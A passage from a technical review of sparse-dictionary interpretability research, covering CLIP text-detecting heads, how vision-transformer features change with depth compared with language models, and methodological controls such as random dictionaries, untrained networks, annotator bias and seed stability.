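The largest gain was 46.9 percentage points, for ViT-H/14 on Disentangling, which has only 171 images. As a control, the researchers suppressed 20 random sets of late heads in each model. On the edited images, the average effect of these sets ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9 across models. Suppressing the heads chosen by clarity produced gains of 12.8 to 23.3 points and beat the best random set in every model, though only by 0.2 points in the largest one.

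The heads appear to detect the look of writing more than its meaning. Scrambled letter shapes produced nearly the same ranking of heads as real words in ViT-B/16 (a correlation of 0.98) and a similar one in ViT-H/14 (0.79). The heads also differ in how well they locate particular words. In ViT-B/16, head 7 of layer 10 located the word "cauliflower" on a picture of a boar but missed "pot" on a picture of a melon. Head 11 of layer 11 located "pot" but covered only part of "cauliflower".

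Two of the controls weaken the account. In ViT-B/16, a plain border without text ranked the heads almost as well as real words did, so some of its "text heads" may respond to any added border. In ViT-H/14, the ranking depended on writing. The dictionaries also weren't needed to find the heads, since a gradient-based ranking without a dictionary predicted the effect of suppressing a head slightly better than the dictionary's text attribution score. The dictionaries were most useful for the clarity score, which needs no added text, and those that mixed all the heads gave a much worse clarity ranking.

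Liu and colleagues chose their text heads from CLIP's last layers, so the result doesn't show that CLIP processes text only there. They also computed how well the two scores agree at earlier depths. In the first few layers they examined in ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, the agreement fluctuated around zero. It became consistently positive from about the middle of the network and was positive in all 29 late layers they studied. They conclude that text processing concentrates in the late layers. But the clarity score assumes that features without text respond to coherent objects, which isn't true of an early feature for lines or colours. The low agreement in early layers might therefore come from the score and not from an absence of text features.

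### Newer encoders

Much of the evidence on depth concerns models from 2021 to 2023. Liu and colleagues also trained dictionaries on the image encoders of three newer vision-language models: Gemma 3 (whose encoder is SigLIP), Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. All three encoders had features for signs, advertisements and other writing. One InternVL feature was active on typewriter keys, engraved bottles and stamped metal.

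The causal evidence was weaker than for CLIP. Suppressing the selected heads slightly improved answers to questions about images with misleading text in Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, and had no effect in InternVL3.5. It was clearly better than suppressing the same number of random heads only on the hardest questions, with 28 more correct answers out of 3,166. The language model in these systems receives all the patch tokens, so information about the text may still reach it when a few heads are suppressed.

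Neither this work nor the earlier dictionary studies of DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 sort features by type from the first layer to the last, so they can't test whether newer encoders have the same profile.

### At what depth do the models begin to differ?

The three models have similar example circuits up to about the middle of the network, and CLIP and DINOv2 clearly differ at layer 11 of 12. The difference could start anywhere in between, or earlier, in features that nobody has compared.

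CLIP's circuit for a mobile phone has a feature for keypads in layer 6, one for devices with buttons in layer 7, one for devices that display the time in layer 8, and features for communication devices in layers 9 and 10. The button feature also appears in CLIP's circuit for an oscilloscope. One would expect training on captions to lead a model to group objects by what they are for, so these features suggest that the models may diverge after about layer 6. But this is one circuit, the researchers chose the feature names, and they didn't look for matching features in DINOv2.

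A better test could start with the dictionaries that Joseph and colleagues released for every layer of CLIP and DINO. Researchers could show each model the same concepts as photographs, drawings, symbols and written names, and find the first layer at which a single feature responds to all the versions of a concept and to little else. If CLIP's late features depend on training with captions, such features should appear in CLIP several layers before the end of the network, and should rarely appear in DINO for concepts whose examples look different.

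## Where do vision and language models differ across depth?

Like a vision transformer, a language model such as GPT-2 has a stack of layers and a residual stream, but its tokens are words or pieces of words, and at each one it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its sparse dictionary features go from particular tokens to more abstract content and then back to particular tokens. Features in an image encoder also become more abstract with depth, but they don't return to individual patches.

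### The language profile

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun and Stolfo, 2025) studied "dense" features, which are active on an unusually large share of tokens. In early layers these features mostly followed the structure of the text. In the middle layers they related more to meaning, and in the last layers they acted on the output, for example as signals for particular letters. The density seems to come from the network itself rather than from dictionary training. When Sun and Stolfo removed the part of the activations that dense features describe and trained new dictionaries on the rest, the new dictionaries tended not to develop dense features.

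In early layers, ordinary features are similar to dense ones. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that features in early layers responded most often to single tokens, and those in later layers to pairs of tokens. About three quarters of the features examined responded to some token on its own.

The clearest evidence for a return to tokens comes from a multilingual model. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a search of two million features from all layers of Llama 3.2 1B, which found only 540 specific to a language, mostly in the middle and late layers. Features that responded to between 9 and 15 languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers. The researchers interpret this as support for an older proposal that early layers turn words into a language-independent representation, middle layers process it, and late layers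 turn it back into the words of one language. Because the 540 features are a tiny fraction of the total, they show where language-specific features occur but not what a typical late-layer feature does.

### A word piece and a patch

The word "apple" enters a language model as a token that already names something. The model has a fixed list of tokens, usually tens of thousands or more, and a learned vector for each. Later layers can use the context to distinguish the fruit from the company.

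A vision transformer has no fixed vocabulary like a language model's. A 16-pixel patch consists of 768 colour values, each with 256 possible levels, so there are about 10^1,849 possible patches, and hardly any of them means much alone. In the supervised ViT's circuit for a Granny Smith, the features in the first six layers detect only green, and a feature for round fruits doesn't appear until layer 8. A language model gets the equivalent of that feature with its input.

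Early language features are therefore easier to name than early vision features. If a feature is active whenever the token is "apple", an annotator can tell what it means from the text. To interpret an early vision feature, someone has to crop and compare the image patches that activate it.

Language models and ViTs both carry their input forward through the layers, but the input is a word in a language model and a small piece of an image in a ViT. *Tokenized SAEs* compared activations in longer texts with activations for single tokens and found a very close match at every layer. The closest match was often a token nearly identical to the one at that position. Raghu and colleagues found something similar in a ViT, where each patch token in the final layer most resembled its own input patch.

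*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* notes that both vision transformers and language models have position features. Sun and Stolfo found that position tracking is one type of dense feature in language models. Position in text is one-dimensional, while early ViT features cover rows, columns and single patches. In this respect, a vision transformer is closer to a language model than to InceptionV1, which has no known family of position features.

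Early layers may also settle at different times during training. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) followed a language model, Pythia-410M, through its training checkpoints and found that the earliest layers changed very little after the initial phase, while the middle layers changed most. Järve and colleagues found nearly the reverse in a small ViT, where features in deep layers became stable first. This might be because a language model starts with ready-made units, while a ViT has to learn its own from pixels. However, Skean and colleagues tracked summary statistics of text tokens, while Järve and colleagues matched features on the CLS token, which has little content in early layers.

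### Two kinds of abstraction

Raters found the middle layers of a ViT the hardest to interpret, and the Yonsei team points to similar observations in language models. A geometric measure called intrinsic dimension also suggests that something distinctive happens in the middle layers of language models. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways a set of activations varies. For example, points along a curved wire in a room have an intrinsic dimension of 1, although locating each one in the room takes three coordinates.

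*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) found that intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of variables needed to describe a layer's activations, rises to a peak inside language models. The peak was much lower for random text and absent in untrained models, so it reflects something the network learned. Activations at the peak in one model could predict those at the peak in another, but not the initial representation of the text or the activations in later layers. Around the peak, the activations' performance on tests of syntax and meaning also improved from poor to fair.

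*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) finds a similar pattern in transformers trained to reconstruct images and in others trained on protein sequences. The intrinsic dimension rose in the first layers, fell in the middle ones, and then stayed level or formed a second, lower peak. Information about meaning was easiest to extract where the first peak ended. The pattern may not hold for CLIP, DINOv2 or supervised ViTs, which are trained on different tasks.

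"Abstract" also means different things in research on language and vision models. A Llama feature that responds to the same idea in a dozen languages is abstract in a way that can be checked, because the idea stays the same while the words change. The middle-layer ViT features that the Yonsei team calls abstract represent geometric relations, such as vanishing points, which are hard to label because people rarely name them.

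In Llama, the features that many languages share are concentrated well before the last layer. The visual counterpart would be a feature that works across photographs, drawings and symbols. Stevens and colleagues found such features in CLIP, including ones for Brazil and for accidents, at layer 11 of 12. If CLIP's features of this kind turn out to be mostly late, the two models differ in the depth at which they are most abstract, as well as in how their final layers behave.

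### Back to words, or on to a summary

A language model outputs a score for each token in its vocabulary. Even if its middle layers represent the idea of a dog, it still has to select "dog" or "dogs", with or without a capital letter, or "chien" if the text is in French. One would therefore expect late features for particular languages and letters.

A language model predicts the next token at every position, which none of the three image encoders has to do. CLIP takes its output from the CLS token and discards the patch tokens after the last layer.

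Late features in image encoders are still tied to the output, as in the Granny Smith circuit. Because this output is a high-level description of the image, features can become more abstract and more closely tied to it at the same time. Towards the end of a language model, features become less abstract as they become more closely tied to the output, which is a particular string of letters.

### How many features are active at once?

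In their work on steering, Joseph and colleagues also found that a patch token of CLIP ViT-B/32 had 300 to 700 active features, while a GPT-2 token had 20 to 50 on average. They describe CLIP's counts as 3 to 14 times higher, but their ranges give ratios from 6 (300 / 50) to 35 (700 / 20). Comparing the two low ends gives 15 and comparing the two high ends gives 14, so 14 is a reasonable typical value, not a maximum.

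Joseph and colleagues' follow-up paper on their software, *Prisma*, gives slightly different figures. It puts the L0 of GPT-2 Small at 12 to 74 and that of CLIP at more than 500 per patch, at least about 7 times as high. Network size can't explain the gap, because both have 12 layers and 768 neurons per token.

Some of the difference might come from how the dictionaries were trained. The GPT-2 dictionaries came from a separate release by Bloom, so their sparsity settings may have been different. The table shows results from Joseph and colleagues, who varied only the penalty weight, λ, for dictionaries on the MLP outputs of two CLIP layers.

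| λ | Layer 0: L0 | Layer 0: FVU | Layer 3: L0 | Layer 3: FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 57 | 11% | 417 | 22% |
| 0.00008 | 85 | 9% | 573 | 18% |
| 0.00005 | 160 | 6% | 973 | 11% |
| 0.00001 | 598 | 1% | 1,978 | 2% |

For layer 0, a tenfold change in the sparsity penalty changes L0, the number of active features, tenfold. At the strongest penalty, L0 is within GPT-2's range and the dictionary still explains 89% of the variance. For layer 3, the same penalty leaves over 400 features active and more than a fifth of the variance unexplained. These results are for MLP outputs, while the comparison with GPT-2 uses the residual stream. The penalty could have a similar effect there.

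Comparing errors at the same number of active features is fairer. With 64 active features per token, the CLIP dictionaries for the residual stream had an FVU of 17% to 32% across layers 1 to 11. Joseph and colleagues report that features were still polysemantic with 64 or 128 active per token, which suggests that CLIP needs more. They also cite research in which language dictionaries worked best with 32 to 256 active features, and the top of that range isn't far below 300.

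L0 also depends on the width of the dictionary. In the earlier example of a blue bird on a twig, a small dictionary reconstructed the patch's activation (10, 5, 1) as 10 units of "blue plumage" and 5 of "thin branch". A wider dictionary might include a "blue bird on a twig" feature with the direction (0.894, 0.447, 0). An activation of 11.2 on this feature alone gives the same reconstruction, (10, 5, 0). L0 falls from 2 to 1, and the L1 penalty also falls because the activations now add up to 11.2 instead of 15. Extra width can also raise L0, if the added features capture details that the smaller dictionary left out. So L0 values are comparable only between dictionaries of similar width, with a similar FVU.

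Some of the gap may still be real, and Joseph and colleagues offer four possible reasons:

- Images may contain more information per token than text, and may lack the pattern in which a few items are very common and most are rare.
- CLIP ViT-B/32 cuts an image into about 50 tokens, whereas GPT-2 can take 1,024, so each visual token has to hold more.
- The CLS token and the patch tokens have different roles and may need different numbers of features.
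- The training methods come from language research and may not suit images.

Whether the number of tokens per input explains the gap in active features between vision and language models depends on what length of text counts as equivalent to one image. An image with 50 tokens and 500 active features on each has 25,000 in total. A GPT-2 text of 1,024 tokens, the longest the model accepts, has between 12,000 and 76,000, so the gap disappears. A text of 50 tokens would have between 600 and 3,700, and the gap would be back.

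Differences in patch size fit this explanation better. Lim and colleagues' dictionaries for a CLIP model with 16-pixel patches had 149 to 299 active features per token, compared with 300 to 700 for 32-pixel patches. Their training recipe also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Joseph and colleagues report that the number of active features per token stays fairly constant across the layers of a language model. CLIP's patch tokens also keep high counts throughout, so patches and words differ mainly in the size of the count rather than in how it changes with depth. The CLS token is an exception. Its count is close to GPT-2's in the first layers and rises later. The early resemblance is probably a coincidence, because the token holds so little information about the image at that point.

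### Images or training objective?

GPT-2 and CLIP's image encoder differ in both input and training objective, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Models that combine inputs and objectives in other ways can help separate the two effects.

Skean and colleagues compared several such models without using dictionaries, by measuring how well each layer's activations worked for other tasks. For image models, they predicted the ImageNet class with a simple classifier (a probe). For language models, they used 32 tasks such as classifying, grouping and ranking texts.

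| Model | Input | What it learned to predict | Layer with the best results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Llama 3 | Text | The next token | Often around the middle |
| BERT | Text | Hidden words, from the words on both sides | An intermediate layer |
| Supervised ViT | Images | Class labels | The last |
| DINOv2 | Images | The output for another crop | The last |
| BEiT, MAE | Images | Hidden patches | The last |
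| AIM | Images | The next patch | An intermediate layer |

AIM is the most informative model in the table because it is an image model, yet its best layer was in the interior of the network, as in a language model. *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (El-Nouby, Klein and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was trained at Apple on two billion images. AIM is autoregressive, meaning that it goes through the patches row by row and predicts the pixels of each one from those before it, as a language model predicts the next word.

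Skean and colleagues also measured how varied the tokens of a single input are at each layer. If Z is a matrix with one row per token and λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, the entropy is

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλ

The entropy of the eigenvalues measures how much the token vectors of an input differ. It is 0.69 for two tokens with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and zero if both are (1, 0). In the language model Pythia, the entropy drops in the middle layers, so the tokens of a text become more alike there. The same drop occurs in AIM, an image model, but in BERT, a language model, the entropy stays high. Skean and colleagues conclude that the training objective, not the kind of data, produces the middle-layer pattern.

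The paper's own results for BERT and BEiT complicate this conclusion. The two models have similar training tasks, since BERT fills in hidden words and BEiT fills in hidden image patches, and neither is autoregressive. But BERT did best at an intermediate layer, while BEiT did best at the last. Either the type of data matters, or the tests weren't equivalent. The second possibility is serious, because predicting ImageNet classes is close to what the supervised ViT learned to do, while sorting texts by topic is fairly different from predicting the next word.

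Another difficulty is that El-Nouby and colleagues trained AIM with 12 extra MLP blocks on top of the network, then discarded them. These blocks are meant to keep the main network from becoming too specialised in its training task. If they had worked perfectly, the conversion back to pixels would have happened in them, and the main network would have had no reason to do worse in its last layers. It did do worse, which suggests that the blocks only partly protect it or that the pattern has another source, such as the restriction to earlier patches.

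These experiments measure how useful a layer is, so they don't show which features appear there. Training a dictionary on each layer of AIM would show this more directly. If the objective causes the return to tokens, features for colour and texture should become more common again in AIM's last layers.

CLIP's text encoder would be the reverse test, since it takes in text but is trained to match that text to images. OpenAI's version processes words from left to right, like GPT-2, but isn't trained to predict the next word. If the training objective determines how features change with depth, the encoder's late features should describe what a caption depicts, and few should represent particular word endings or letters. Neither Skean and colleagues nor a later, larger comparison tested this encoder.

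Evidence from CLIP-style image encoders suggests that autoregression isn't the only reason a model's best layer can come before its last. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a large encoder at Meta to match images and videos with captions. Its output was excellent for classifying and retrieving images, but intermediate layers were best for answering questions about images, detecting objects and estimating depth. The best layer differed from task to task. The last layers had become specialised in producing summaries that match captions, and these can leave out where things are.

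Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) made the larger comparison in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, testing 15 image models on 18 image datasets and nine language models on 24 text tasks. They tested eight places within each layer, such as the output of the attention step and the residual stream. In the image models, the best place was most often in the last layer, while in the language models it was between 50% and 70% of the way through.

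That agrees with the broad contrast, but for language models the advantage of the middle layers was small in the residual stream, where most dictionaries are trained. Moving from the last layer to 60% depth changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 percentage points, and by about half a point on average. Using the rescaled vector that enters the MLP at that depth instead gave an average gain of 2.4 points.

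Choosing the best place in the network instead of the final residual stream improved the accuracy of AIMv2, the autoregressive successor to AIM, by 1.8 points on average. The gain was 1.7 points for DINOv3, 2.4 for DINOv2 and 4.4 for the supervised ViT. If autoregressive training were the main reason for strong intermediate layers, AIMv2 should have gained most. These figures are a weak test of depth alone, because they also reflect the choice of place within a layer and are smaller for models trained on more data.

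The kind of image had a clearer effect on which layer worked best. Odonnat and colleagues trained classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on versions with blur, noise or altered contrast. The best layer came earlier as the distortion grew stronger. For a collection of quick hand drawings, intermediate layers also beat the last one, even in DINOv3.

They then fine-tuned an image model on new data and tested its layers before and after. Before fine-tuning, accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer when the new images were very different from the original training images. Afterwards, it rose steadily towards the last layer. The architecture and type of input stayed the same, so neither can explain the shift. The last layers had become specialised for the new task, much as a language model's last layers are specialised for predicting the next word. The researchers caution that their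 comparisons between models are observational, since the models differ in size, data and design as well as in objective. The fine-tuning result avoids most of those differences, so it is the best evidence here that what a network's last layers are useful for depends more on what the network learned to produce than on whether it takes in images or text.

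## Could the progression come from the method?

Several choices in a dictionary study are independent of the vision transformer, such as the size of the dictionary, its random starting weights, the images that annotators see and the categories they can choose from. Any of these could create an order from edges to objects or exaggerate a weak one. Researchers have checked some of these possibilities on image encoders and others only on language models. Nobody appears to have run the most important control, which is to train a set of dictionaries on an untrained vision transformer.

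### Do random dictionaries look just as good?

Coherent images are weak evidence that a trained dictionary has found anything if the features of an untrained dictionary also have them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared the dictionaries that Joseph and colleagues had trained for layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of CLIP ViT-B/32 with dictionaries of the same architecture but random weights. From each dictionary they selected features with an activation frequency below 0.1%, and displayed ImageNet images at four levels of each feature's activation, from the strongest down to the 25th percentile.

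Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer single concepts. Many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the researchers conclude that the difference from the random dictionaries isn't always sharp. They compared the images by eye and gave no scores or counts. Their selection rule also left out features that were active on too many patches. CLIP ViT-B/32 has a 7 by 7 grid of patches, so a feature for one row is active on 14% of them, far above the limit. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about position and colour features, which are typical of early layers.

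A random direction can look coherent because a trained network gives similar images similar activations. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and beaches have activations near (5, 1), forests near (1, 5) and streets near (−4, −3). A random feature with the direction (0.8, 0.6) scores about 4.6 on beaches, 3.8 on forests and −5.0 on streets, so its top images are all beaches. Forests appear only at lower scores, so it helps to display images from several activation levels.

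Coherent random features would weaken the claim that a dictionary finds the network's own units, but they would do less to weaken the claim that features change with depth. If random directions picked out colours in layer 2 and animals in layer 10, the change would have to come from the network, because the directions are equally random in both layers. Random directions also do much worse than dictionary features on stricter tests, such as the comparison with the WordNet tree.

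Korznikov and colleagues ran their main tests on language models, using dictionaries with restricted training. A "frozen decoder" keeps its random directions, and a "frozen encoder" keeps the random weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. A "soft-frozen decoder" can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives results for one layer of Gemma 2 2B with 160 active features per token.

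| Dictionary | Variance explained | Accuracy at predicting a concept from one feature | Score for precise edits to the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 72% | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 66% | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 69% | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 64% | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen dictionary also scored 0.88 on an automatic test of interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. The researchers say that their baselines match trained dictionaries. That is fair for the soft-frozen version on some measures, but it overstates how well the other baselines did. Still, a dictionary can score high on interpretability without moving far from its random start.

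### A network that has learned nothing

Testing whether the network's training produces the progression requires a trained dictionary on a network with random weights, whereas a random dictionary on a trained network tests the dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and in another they used the saved weights from before training. They also ran the trained model on noise, with a new random vector for every token.

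A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used that explanation to judge whether highlighted words activated the feature. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, and only the noise version scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

Heap and colleagues then measured how far each feature's activation spreads over different tokens:

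H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i, counted over its top examples. A feature that is active only on "apple" has an entropy H of 0, and one that is equally active on four different words has an entropy of 1.39. In trained models the entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In random models it tended to be lower, and features didn't become more complex with depth. The noise version had high entropy at every layer, so high entropy doesn't prove abstraction and needs to be interpreted alongside the interpretability scores.

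No one appears to have published the equivalent for a vision transformer. An untrained ViT would probably have colour and brightness features at every layer, because the pixels contain them and the residual stream carries them forward. A flat profile like this would show that the network learns the progression. But an untrained network might also produce a small, spurious rise in object features. Random attention mixes patches, so deeper tokens would increasingly reflect the photograph's overall colour. The top images for a "blue" feature might then all show seas and skies, and the Yonsei categories count sky and ground as objects.

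The closest evidence comes from Järve and colleagues, who found far more class-specific features at the end of a ViT's training than after the first epoch. Training therefore produces much of the class structure. But after one epoch the network has already seen every training image, and because the dictionaries are on the CLS token, they can't show whether an untrained network has colour or texture features in its patches.

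### What annotators write down

Suppose a feature responds to black and white stripes. Because ImageNet consists of photographs of objects, many of the feature's top images might show zebras, and an annotator could reasonably label it "zebra". An annotator who saw only the cropped patches would label it "stripes". None of the studies of depth measured how often people name the object when the feature responds to its texture.

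This mistake could create a progression only if it were more common in late layers, which is plausible given what annotators were shown in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. The display included cropped patches, which help most in early layers and encourage labels such as "line" or "texture". It also included class labels, which help most in late layers and encourage naming an object. Some of the difference between layers could therefore come from which part of the display the annotators relied on.

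Because features are named from their strongest activations, a low-level feature can also be mistaken for an object feature. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 patches, of which 300 show dogs' noses and the rest show other dark, round spots. If the noses have the highest activations, the top dozen patches all show noses, and the feature gets an object label even though 97% of its patches show something else. Sampling patches at several activation levels, as Gorton did for InceptionV1 and Korznikov and colleagues did for CLIP, reduces this risk. The Yonsei display relied on the strongest examples.

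The categories may bias the labels towards the expected result. "Line" and "Shape" cover only a line or shape within a patch, so a late feature for a long horizon, or for a round outline that covers 20 patches, fits neither. An annotator who followed the wording would have to label it "Miscellaneous", "Object" or "Semantic", which would lower the share of low-level labels in late layers. This would reinforce any expectation that annotators brought from convolutional networks.

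The team's written definitions, cross-checking and blind ratings only partly reduce these risks. The outside raters judged whether a display was interpretable but assigned no categories, so the category shares that show the progression have not been independently checked. The team said it would release all 6,600 labelled features, which would let others relabel them without knowing the layer.

Interventions help guard against mislabeled features. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the features a dictionary finds as hypotheses to test. For example, a researcher could test a feature labeled "zebra" by showing the network striped sofas. The Yonsei team did something similar with artificial curves, so its curve and position features are better established than its object labels.

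Labeling mistakes can also hide part of a progression. This would happen when a label is based on a feature's strongest patch but that patch isn't the feature's cause, a mismatch Han and colleagues found mostly in late layers.

### A different dictionary at each layer

The Yonsei team chose the size and sparsity of each layer's dictionary to keep the FVU below 0.15. To estimate what each layer needed, it fitted a formula for the reconstruction error:

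L(f, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_f log f + γ log k log f) + exp(ζ + η log k)

Here f is the number of features, k is the number active on each token, and the Greek letters are constants fitted to the results. The formula explained at least 99% of the variation in error in every layer and model. Its second term doesn't contain f, so adding features can reduce the error only to a certain level, and reducing it further requires more active features per token.

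Deeper layers generally needed more features or a larger number of active features, so differences between layers may partly come from differences between their dictionaries. Larger dictionaries tend to have more specific features. For example, if a small dictionary for one layer contains "green", "red" and "round", a larger dictionary for the same layer might add "lime", "tomato" and "tennis ball". The share of object features would rise from 0% to 50% without any change in the network.

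Using the same settings at every layer creates a different problem, because the reconstruction error then varies from layer to layer. But studies that do this are a useful check on whether the progression comes from using larger dictionaries at later layers. Lim and colleagues used the same dictionary size at every layer in *VisualScratchpad* and still described a move from colours and textures to objects. Han and colleagues also kept their settings fixed across layers and found features for abstract ideas in late layers. Neither study counted features by type, but a growing dictionary can't explain what they saw.

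The last two layers in the Yonsei study needed fewer features than the layers just before them. If dictionary size produced the object features, we would expect fewer of them in those two layers. The team does not mention a drop in object features and describes high-level features as becoming more prominent in later layers.

A dictionary might also exaggerate the progression by leaving features out. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations by adding together about 20 directions at a time from a known set of 3,200, then trained dictionaries with the correct size and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance, but three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and TopK recovered 43%. The directions they recovered were mostly the common ones.

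In a vision transformer, a colour or position is present on far more patches than any one kind of object. If early layers contain faint information about objects, a dictionary might use its features on colours and positions and miss the objects, which would make the early layers look more low-level than they are. The Yonsei dictionaries use TopK and explain at least 85% of the variance, so they may miss less than the dictionaries in the artificial test, but explaining that much variance doesn't rule out missed objects.

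### Another seed, another dictionary

Two dictionaries trained on the same activations can learn different features if they start from different random weights, which are set by a number called a seed. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured this effect in DINOv2 and in SigLIP, an encoder trained on images and text. Li trained five dictionaries in each setting, took 128 features from each, and paired every feature with its closest match in each of the other four.

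To compare a pair, Li removed each of the two features separately and recorded how the encoder's output changed. If δ is the change from removing the first feature and δ′ the change from removing its counterpart, then

error = ‖δ′ − δ‖² / ‖δ‖²

summed over the test images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. For example, if δ is (4, 0) and δ′ is (3, 1), the error is (1 + 1) / 16 = 0.125 and the pair passes. If δ′ is (2, 2), the error is 8 / 16 = 0.5 and the pair fails.

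| Setting | Features in dictionary | Active per token | Pairs that pass | Features that pass with all four other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 of 12 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 of 12 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 of 12 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 58% |

None of the pairs passed when the second dictionary had random directions, so the recurring features are unlikely to be due to chance. This is better evidence for dictionaries than showing coherent images.

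In DINOv2's layer 6, though, most features don't recur from one dictionary to the other. Only 512 of the 2,560 pairs had closely aligned weights, and replacing a feature with a combination of several from the other dictionary seldom helped. Layer 11 had a pass rate of 41% with the same dictionary size, but its dictionaries also had many more close matches, so depth alone may not explain the difference. Halving the dictionary at layer 11 raised the pass rate to 70%, so dictionary size affects how reproducible the features are.

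Li trained each dictionary on tokens from only 4,000 photographs, about a million tokens for DINOv2, and more data might produce better agreement. The results don't directly apply to the Yonsei dictionaries, which used TopK and the whole ImageNet training set.

For the depth profile, individual features matter less than the proportion of each type. Two dictionaries could contain different object features but the same proportion of them. Nobody appears to have tested this by labelling dictionaries from two seeds at every layer. Li tried to check whether recurring features keep the same name, but could name too few features with the available object annotations to tell. Instability is a bigger problem for circuits, because a circuit for a Granny Smith consists of particular features, and a new seed might replace some of them.

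### Separating the model from the method

The following experiment on a single supervised ViT-B/16 would address most of these objections:

1. Make a second copy of the network with random weights that match the mean and variance of each trained matrix, as Heap and colleagues did.
2. At every layer of both networks, train dictionaries of several sizes and sparsity levels, from three seeds. Compare layers once with identical settings and once with equal FVU.
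3. Mix features from all the layers and both networks. Ask people from outside the field to label them without class names, using patches from several levels of activation, and have two people label each feature.
4. Test the labels with altered photographs, such as a zebra with a plain brown coat and a sofa with zebra stripes.

With one dictionary setting, labelling 200 features per layer across 11 layers, three seeds and two networks would mean labelling 13,200 features, twice as many as the Yonsei team did. If the share of object features rose from 5% to 60% in the trained network and from 5% to 20% in the random one, the method would account for 15 percentage points of the rise and training for the other 40. If the share rose equally in both, the progression would be an artefact of the method.

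An easier first step would be to relabel a sample of the existing features with the layer numbers hidden. This would test whether the annotators' expectations influenced the labels, although annotators could still guess the layer from the images.

### Which objections affect the most evidence?

The table ranks the objections by how much of the evidence each one touches.

| Objection | Evidence it affects | Evidence it largely leaves alone |
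|---|---|---|
| No dictionaries on an untrained ViT | Every depth profile, whether people or formulas produced it, as evidence of something learned | Circuits and interventions that explain correct predictions |
| Biased labels | All counts and examples of feature types, and the names in circuits | Tuning curves, position tests, matches with WordNet, overlap between photographs of a class |
| Dictionary settings that vary with depth | The Yonsei shares | Studies with the same dictionary size at every layer |
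| Different features from different seeds | Individual features and circuits | Shares of feature types, if they are stable |
| Coherent images from random directions | Interpretability ratings, and the claim that features are the network's own units | The order of types across layers |

The missing control affects the most evidence, but labelling bias is more likely to overturn the result. When researchers ran the control in language models, the measure of abstraction rose with depth only in trained networks. Labelling bias affects all the evidence that describes feature types directly, and it could easily increase the apparent share of objects in late layers. To produce the whole progression, however, it would have to make a roughly constant mixture look dominated by colours and lines in early layers and by objects in late ones. Annotators would have to mislabel a large part of the features,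 and the artificial curves show that at least some of the early labels are right.
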